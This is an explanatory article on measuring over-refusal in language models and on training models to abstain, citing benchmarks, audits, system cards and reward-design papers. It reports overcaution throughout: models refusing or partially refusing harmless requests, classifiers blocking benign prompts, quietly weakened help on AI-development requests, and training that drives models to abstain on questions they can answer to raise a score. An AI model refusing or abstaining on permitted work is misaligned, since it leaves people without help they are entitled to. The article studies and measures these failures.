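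The researchers graded the replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might say that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time there. Counting partial refusals raised Llama 2's refusal rate on safe prompts from 38% to 60% with the standing instructions Meta originally supplied, and from 14% to 30% without them. GPT-4 fully refused 6% of the safe prompts and partially refused 2%, and it refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. Meta dropped the instructions after criticism that included an early version of the paper.

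Newer models soon did well on XSTest. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate *OR-Bench*'s 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. One model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones on a similar theme. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark also has about 600 harmful prompts and a "hard" set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused.

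Among 32 models, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On the hard set of harmless prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused 91%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% and GPT-4o 7%. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard set and the 2024 version 13%, but the 2024 version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. These results are dated, but they show why a fall in over-refusal isn't necessarily an improvement.

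Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught three small models to refuse harmful prompts, and the models' refusals of harmless-looking prompts also rose. Two of the models ended up refusing more than 90% of the harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of the harmless-looking ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the models treating the two kinds of prompt as very similar, so that training on one also changes the response to the other.

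*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) added two tests. XSB has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, and labels the words in each that might trigger a refusal. A tester can use the labels to check whether a model reacts to those words or to the whole request. The multi-turn version, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a game, with 20 prompts in each.

On XSB, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 4% of the safe prompts, Llama 3.3 5%, DeepSeek-Coder 21% and Qwen2-VL 27%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that matches its rate on role-play prompts alone.) Qwen2-VL also had the highest refusal rate on unsafe prompts, 91%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1. Its J was lower, at about 0.63 against 0.77, because its refusal rate was 23 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's on safe prompts but only 10 points higher on unsafe ones.

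The multi-turn test was harder. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts in a scenario but 56% of all 20, which implies about 51% for the last 15. Every MS-XSB prompt is meant to be safe in its scenario, so a model that always complied would get a perfect score. MS-XSB results therefore need to be read alongside results from a test with harmful prompts.

### The May 2026 audit

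Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. (The results list 22.) They used OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about groups of people: ToxiGen, which contains both hate speech and harmless statements, and BOLD, which draws on Wikipedia and is mostly harmless.

A language model graded each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely, so a model can avoid harmful compliance by either refusing or answering safely. Lower is better for both rates. The table shows eight of the models.

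| | OR-Bench: over-refusal | OR-Bench: harmful compliance | XSTest: over-refusal | XSTest: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% | **0.0%** |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9% | **0.0%** | 4.9% | **0.0%** |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | **0.0%** |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3% | **0.0%** | **0.0%** | **0.0%** |
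| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | **0.0%** | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | **0.0%** | 13.8% | **0.0%** | 2.0% |

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between models' refusal rates and their harmful compliance rates on OR-Bench, and concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting its harmful compliance. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.4, though with so few models even that could be due to chance.

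Six other models refused between 7.5% and 11.2% of the harmless prompts, and none of them gave unsafe answers to more than 2.4% of the harmful ones. The nine models that refused less than 1% of the harmless prompts gave unsafe answers to between zero and 29.7% of the harmful ones. Models that refused many harmless prompts therefore usually gave few unsafe answers, but a model could give few unsafe answers without refusing many harmless prompts, as the three Qwen 2.5 models did.

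A refusal rate from a single benchmark can also be misleading. Airavata refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but fewer than 2% of XSTest's, while Teuken refused more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. Averages can hide differences in how often models refuse prompts about different groups of people. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

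The audit's over-refusal figures are more dependable than its harmful compliance figures. When a second model graded the same replies, the two graders' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. The graders disagreed most about replies that gave some help along with a warning. The audit covered no closed commercial models, and many of the models it covered are now old.

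### Figures for commercial models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions that differed mainly in the target protein. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, the "dual-use" version used one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin, and the third fell in between. A separate set of 15 prompts had openly harmful aims. In the table, the second-to-last column gives J when the dual-use prompts are treated as the requests a model should refuse, and the last column gives J when the openly harmful prompts are.

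| | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.20 | **3.0%** | 81.7% | **0.79** | **0.97** |

Kimi refused the most prompts overall, but it refused harmless and dual-use ones at nearly the same rate. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the refusal rate on harmless prompts more than doubled while the rate on dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so a score based only on dual-use prompts would have shown no change.

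Gemini's J depends on which prompts a model should refuse. Gemini recognised nearly all the openly harmful prompts but seldom refused the dual-use ones. Those described legitimate research, and some biologists would want a model to answer them, so a high refusal rate on them isn't clearly a success.

Developers' system cards, their own reports on their models, sometimes describe over-refusal in words. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Both statements can be true because they cover different subjects. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model refused malicious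 requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on programming tasks related to cybersecurity, but it also over-refused more.

Some refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that some companies use to block requests before they reach the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts these separately from the model's own refusals on OR-Bench's hard set. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Counting only the model's refusals would have given about a quarter of the over-refusal rate that users faced.

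The same study sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to several models. Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 of those sent to Opus 5, including 517 that the original tests had labelled harmless. OpenAI's policy checks blocked 146 of those sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's blocked 38 for one Gemini model and 19 for another. These counts leave out refusals that the models wrote themselves, so they don't show which company's users were refused least often.

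Some systems pass a blocked request to a fallback model. Before the launch of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It counted the fallback model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A buyer needs both, because the first describes the whole service and the second shows how often the model they are paying for is unavailable.

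### From test prompts to ordinary use

Over-refusal benchmarks contain prompts designed to look harmful, so their refusal rates greatly overstate how often a model refuses ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues built their benchmark partly because random samples of natural prompts produced very few refusals. The benchmark's hard set overstates the rate further because it consists of prompts that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full 80,000 prompts and 99.8% of the hard set.

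To estimate an everyday refusal rate, a tester needs to know how often the intended users send such prompts. Suppose a model refuses 23.6% of harmless requests that look harmful, as Opus 5 and its classifier did on the hard set, and 0.1% of all other harmless requests. If 1% of a typical user's requests look harmful, the model refuses about 0.3% of that user's requests overall. For someone in computer security, half of whose requests might look harmful, it refuses about 12%, a difference that an average across all users would hide.

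The tests also contain some prompts that aren't harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed their automated check might be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be as many as 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard set. Models refuse harmful prompts more readily, so a hard set made of prompts that several models refused would tend to contain a larger share of harmful ones. Testers can remove these by hand. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts.

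Other labels depend on whether the model believes the user. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, a question a model should answer. In MS-XSB, a request may be safe only because of its scenario, which a model can't verify. When reviewers disagree about such prompts, a report should count them separately instead of treating every refusal as an error.

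### Replies that refusal counts miss

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when a grader judged the replies, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the grader 11.5%, because the search missed refusals that the model worded more conversationally.

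Even a good judge will overlook partial answers if it can only label replies as refusals or answers. Weidener and colleagues counted partial answers separately, defining them as replies that left out important parts of the task and added caveats. Across all the models, 20% of replies to the harmless prompts were outright or indirect refusals, and including partial answers raised the figure to 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to another 64%, so it usually didn't give full help despite its low refusal rate.

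In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on replies to harmful requests that explained the danger but left out stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Counting those phrases would probably have shown fewer refusals whether or not the models had become more helpful, so Kim and Kim used a judge that didn't count partial refusals or overcautious replies as real answers. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 39% when its training included the stock phrases. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

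Sometimes a developer limits a model's help without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, highlighted a passage in the Fable 5 system card about requests to help develop advanced language models. Anthropic's safeguards made the model less effective on these requests, and users would not have known. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic called this the "wrong tradeoff" within two days of the launch. The company began sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice that software could record. Before this change, a tester counting refusals would have found none and could have mistaken the weaker answers for a lack of ability.

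### Grading the reply instead of counting refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion method scores replies on safety and helpfulness, and doesn't treat refusal as a goal in itself. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. That works badly when the same question could come from a student or a criminal. The new method lets a model give general information while leaving out details that would make harm easier.

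During training, one grader gives each reply a safety score, s, and another gives it a helpfulness score, h. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A reply can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The table illustrates this with invented scores for replies to a request that could have a good or bad purpose.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
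|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General overview without dangerous details | 1 | 0.7 | **0.7** |
| Full answer with some risky details | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full answer with clearly dangerous details | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model receives no reward if it flatly refuses every request or gives only dangerous answers. A full answer to a harmless request can receive a reward of 1, so a model that offers only alternatives receives less on harmless requests than it could.

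The OpenAI researchers tested the method on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts related to safety. They first compared two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were also more helpful, by more than a full point on a four-point scale for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining harmful requests in better ways rather than from less over-refusal.

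They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which had the older training. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% of o3's. The models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole gap.

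Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal or harmful activities. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the older method. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the older method's reply more helpful 30% of the time.

The automatic helpfulness figures cover only safe replies, so they need to be read alongside the safety rate, which the researchers provide. Selective accuracy needs a second figure for the same reason. Someone using this approach to measure over-refusal should also report helpfulness separately for harmless requests. Otherwise, a model could appear to improve by replacing refusals with vague overviews, which would lower its refusal rate without giving users the help they need.

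Researchers have continued to look for better ways for models to decline requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, leaves the decision to refuse unchanged but steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### When over-refusal is worth its cost

If the possible harm is severe, even an ideal policy will refuse many harmless requests. Suppose that answering a harmful request does H times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. Refusing is then the better choice when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds

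1 / (1 + H).

The threshold for withholding an uncertain answer came from the same reasoning. If H is 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%, and among requests just above it, nearly 10,000 are harmless for each harmful one. Few people would object to that ratio if the harmful request could help someone cause mass deaths. H is far lower for help with minor vandalism, and the same ratio would be absurd there. H should include only the harm that the model's answer adds, since many people with bad intentions could find the information elsewhere or would never act on it.

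According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic set a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and it accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses. The company reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, defends the approach on practical grounds. It estimates that Fable 5 passes about 5% of a typical user's requests to the weaker Opus model. It argues that without the safeguards, Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable, and users would have had Opus for everything. It still calls for cutting the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests aren't malicious.

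This is a good argument for releasing a model with strict safeguards, but it doesn't justify a safety score that ignores the harmless requests they block. The fallback makes each mistaken block less disruptive, but without a published rate of such blocks, nobody outside the company can tell whether the margin is wider than it needs to be. Opus 4.7's refusals of harmless biology prompts rose with no measured gain on dual-use ones. There may have been a gain against threats the test didn't cover, but Anthropic would have to show it.

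A developer can report how often its safeguards block harmless requests without revealing how the safeguards work. Reviewers could check a random sample of blocked requests from ordinary use, with personal details removed, and estimate how many were harmless. The developer could then publish that number as a share of all harmless requests, broken down by subject and by whether the user got a refusal or a fallback answer. This would let a biologist see if harmless biology requests are blocked unusually often, even when the overall rate is low.

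## Training models on scores that reward abstention

Developers can also train models on a score. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a program scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is plain accuracy, which favours guessing. This may be why the two reasoning models in AbstentionBench abstained less than the models they were built from. A developer can discourage guessing by rewarding abstentions more than errors, but sometimes the model then learns to abstain on every question because doing so raises its score.

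### Early training on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to copy examples that answer "I don't know" to questions it has failed, without using a reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of it as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the target answer to "I don't know" only if every answer was wrong.

Across four sets of factual questions, this cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61% to 11%, but it also cut right answers from 23% to 10%. The model abstained on the remaining 79%. The caution also spread to school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. A model that had solved 83% of the problems solved 2% after R-Tuning and abstained on 91%.

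These figures come from a paper promoting a rival method, and R-Tuning hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate when the model could consult retrieved documents. Still, results like these encouraged researchers to try rewards, which can adjust as the model's knowledge changes during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried adding fixed labels for unknown questions to their reward. The average net score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

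### How a three-way reward sets the threshold

A three-way reward gives 1 point for a right answer and *a* points for an abstention, and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. Answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (*L* + *a*)/(1 + *L*). *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) applied this idea to a system that looked up answers in a database of linked facts. The share of its answers that were right rose from 25% to 40%, but it stopped answering some questions it had previously got right.

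TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Wei, Yang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with other rewards for abstaining. The table shows the results on CRAG, the set of factual questions they used for training and testing, when the models were given retrieved documents.

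| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | **57.7%** | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | **15.8%** | 33.7% |

They conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining because it gives the highest net score. But the net score also has a threshold of 50%, so it favours the model trained at that threshold. If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the most cautious model is best, with 3 points per hundred questions against −2 for the middle one.

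TruthRL applies the reward through group-based reinforcement learning. The model gives a group of replies to the same question, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group of eight has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is 0.25 and the abstentions become less likely. Abstentions scored as errors can never be above average, and they soon disappeared in the TruthRL experiments.

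### Where the fall in errors came from

The table compares models before and after four kinds of training. For Reinforced Hesitation, "before" means the same model trained without an error penalty. Some of the shares for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the other published figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32% → 31% | 53% → 21% | 15% → 49% |
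| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 38% → 44% | 54% → 19% | 8% → 37% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, Qwen3.5-4B, L = 1 | 89% → 88% | 11% → 6% | 0% → 6% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, Qwen3.5-4B, L = 10 | 89% → 63% | 11% → 3% | 0% → 34% |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5 3B, answerable questions | 49% → 57% | 32% → 22% | 19% → 20% |
| KERLQA, mT5-large, English | 67% → 69% | 33% → 11% | 0% → 20% |

**TruthRL.** Without documents, Llama gave slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so the improvement came from answering fewer questions and selecting them reasonably well. With documents, it also gave more right answers. But the same model trained only to be right got 52% right and 48% wrong. Compared with that version, the TruthRL model gave 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That is good selection, though the comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that an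 untrained model with a semantic entropy cut-off selected questions about as well. Unlike R-Tuning, TruthRL did not harm the model's mathematics. Accuracy rose from 83% to 85%, with 3% abstentions.

**Reinforced Hesitation.** In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several error penalties. The table shows results for 2,538 of the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. No penalty increased the number of right answers, so the fall in errors came from selection and lower coverage. Raising the penalty from L = 1 to L = 10 led to about 25 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer errors per hundred problems. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

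A second experiment, with logic puzzles, suggests that some of the abstentions were needless. A model trained with L = 1 got 77.5% of the puzzles right and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked again after each abstention, up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. Asking again removed 19 abstentions per hundred puzzles, and about 15 of those became right answers. With L = 1, answering should raise the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That success rate probably overstates the model's chance of being right the first time, because it may have answered only when a fresh attempt went well.

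Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on all the penalties, stating the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. Moon had similar trouble training a small model to follow a stated threshold.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model to recognise questions that can't be answered, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. On these, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing and an abstention lost 1 point. Even a wrong answer to an answerable question therefore scores higher than abstaining, so the method teaches a model to abstain when a question is faulty but not when it is likely to get a sound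 question wrong.

It did the first of these well. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%, while false abstention rose only from 19% to 20%. Most of the improvement came from an initial round of training on worked examples, which had already brought abstention on unanswerable questions to 52%. Without the −1 penalty, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions, and false abstention was 36%. The gap between the two rates was about the same as with the penalty, so the penalty mainly made the model abstain less often without making it better at choosing when to abstain.

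Liang and colleagues say the training preserved performance on answerable questions, where accuracy rose from 49% to 57%. However, the same training without any unanswerable questions raised it to 67.5%, so by that comparison, learning to abstain led to about ten fewer correct answers per hundred answerable questions.

**KERLQA.** Ralethe and Buys (2025), in *KERLQA*, combined abstention training with a database of common-sense facts and tested the result in English and four South African languages. They also tried each part separately, which shows what each contributed. On English multiple-choice questions, the database alone raised accuracy from 67% to 70%. Abstention training alone lowered it to 59% but raised selective accuracy from 67% to 84%. With both, accuracy was 69% and selective accuracy 89%. So the database supplied knowledge, and the abstention training supplied selection at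 the price of coverage. (The published accuracy, selective accuracy and abstention rates don't quite agree with one another, so small differences mean little.)

The loss was larger in isiZulu, where adding abstention training to the database lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%. Ralethe and Buys had raised the penalty for needless abstention in the African languages to counter this, but such abstentions were still two to three times as common as in English.

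### Collapse into constant abstention

If a model abstains in all eight of its replies to a question, all eight get the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others and training strengthens none of them. If all eight replies are answers, there is no abstention to reward, so training can't teach the model that abstaining would have scored better, whatever the penalty for errors.

*KARL* (2026) reports that learning halted in this way under a fixed three-way reward. Its remedy is to train for correct answers alone first, then introduce abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a complete collapse on the logic puzzles at L = 20. At L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but this rate fell to 10% by step 300.

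Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how models get into this state in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a model answers a question with probability s, and v is its underlying tendency to answer, so that s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from the original model, whose tendency was v₀. The combined push on v from one question is

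s(1 − s) × [(1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀)].

The first two terms in the brackets are the average gain from answering, and the last pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The gain and the pull are both multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As answers become rarer still, the reward signal and the pull that developers rely on to prevent such drift both approach zero.

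A model's general tendency to answer affects many questions, whereas if it learned about each one separately, those it could answer would push s up. If answering everything loses points on average, the questions it gets wrong therefore also lower its tendency to answer the ones it gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues prove a "collapse law" for a simplified model under these conditions: the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer watching the average reward would see it climb steadily from a negative number towards zero, and could easily mistake this for progress.

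They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7B model also stopped answering by step 10 and started again only after more than 6,000 steps.

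The collapse law also fits the logic puzzles. The model trained there without a penalty got 84% right. At that accuracy, answering everything roughly breaks even at L = 5 and loses points at 10 and 20, the two penalties that caused trouble. (The model was less accurate early in training, so the lower penalties may also have made answering unprofitable for a while.)

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided collapse because answering its training questions earned points on average. But before training, Qwen2.5 7B without documents got 31% of the CRAG test questions right and 48% wrong, and after training it still answered a third of them. Losing points on average therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause collapse. The collapse experiments also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Models that can reason first or abstain in their own words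 may behave differently.

Group-based training can also shift the threshold at which a model learns to answer. If one reply in a group of eight is an answer and the rest are abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. Once answers become rare, a developer who set L = 9 to get a 90% threshold is therefore training the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling more doesn't prevent the collapse, because it doesn't change the average training update from each sampled reply.

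### Rewarding accurate confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question with a confidence score, and software then withholds the low-confidence answers. In their tests, this raised the 1.5B model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence score from the model's internal activity, so the result may not apply to confidence stated in words.

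The best-known reward of this kind is RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). It uses the combined score described earlier, accuracy minus the Brier score. The paper reports that RLCR improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The rewards for four extreme replies show that the balance between accuracy and the Brier score matters.

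| Reply | Brier term alone | RLCR | Two points for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% confident | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, 0% confident | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Rewarding correctness stops the Brier term from rewarding absurd answers, but under RLCR a model whose confidence has fallen to 0% still gains nothing from a right answer. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving right answers a weight above 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that when correctness counts only half as much as the Brier term, a wrong answer earns more than a right one at any confidence below 25%.

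Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score can bring back near-constant abstention. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects to gain 0.3 points for correctness, but it loses an average of 0.61 points on the logarithmic score even if it honestly states 30% confidence. Its expected total is about −0.31, whereas a useless answer given with almost no confidence scores about zero. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained this way often came to state very low confidence and refuse to answer. Training the confidence statement separately from the answer avoided the problem.

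RLCR has no abstention option, so a model can't collapse into abstaining, but its confidence scores may still not be useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that calibration error fell while the model kept using a few confidence values that didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. This made it more like the Doubter in the earlier example. The paper attributes the result to training only being able to reinforce confidence values the model produces, and this model produced very few. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for varied confidence and for the coverage a model achieves at a given error rate. With these rewards, removing the Brier term did little harm and sometimes helped.

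It isn't clear that confidence training beats a three-way reward. On MATH, the Reinforced Hesitation models scored higher than an RLCR-style model with a confidence cut-off whenever errors carried a penalty. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) got inconclusive results from using rewards to train abstention. It got better results from a separate program that learned which answers to release, which raised coverage and lowered the share of released answers that were wrong. The two approaches used different training data, so they aren't directly comparable.

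### Checking a model before and after training

Very different changes can produce the same fall in the error rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and two training methods each produce a version that gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 40.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on questions it used to get right | 12 | 25 |
| Abstentions on questions it used to get wrong | **28** | 15 |
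| Old errors that became right answers | 2 | **15** |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 52% | **65%** |
| Selective accuracy | 67% | 67% |

The forced accuracy is calculated by assuming that each version, if made to answer the questions it now declines, would get right exactly those it used to get right. Version A has learned little but abstains fairly well. Version B has learned a lot, but its abstentions are hardly better than random. Withholding 40 answers at random would leave its selective accuracy at 65%. A developer could improve Version B considerably by changing only when it abstains.

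To tell such cases apart, a tester should save the original model's answers and run the same questions after training, once with abstention allowed and once with a best guess required. If coverage falls but forced accuracy stays the same, as in the collapse experiment, the model is abstaining on questions it can still answer. If forced accuracy falls too, the training has damaged the model's ability to answer. Repeating each question several times helps separate real changes from luck.

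*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports this kind of comparison. Its training replaced 20% to 50% of the wrong short answers with "I do not know" and kept most of the right ones. Such a comparison should also include a subject outside the training data, since R-Tuning's worst result was on mathematics after training on general facts.

Developers can catch a collapse earlier by plotting coverage beside the average reward during training. When abstentions score zero, an average reward that rises from below zero and levels off at zero may mean the model has stopped answering.
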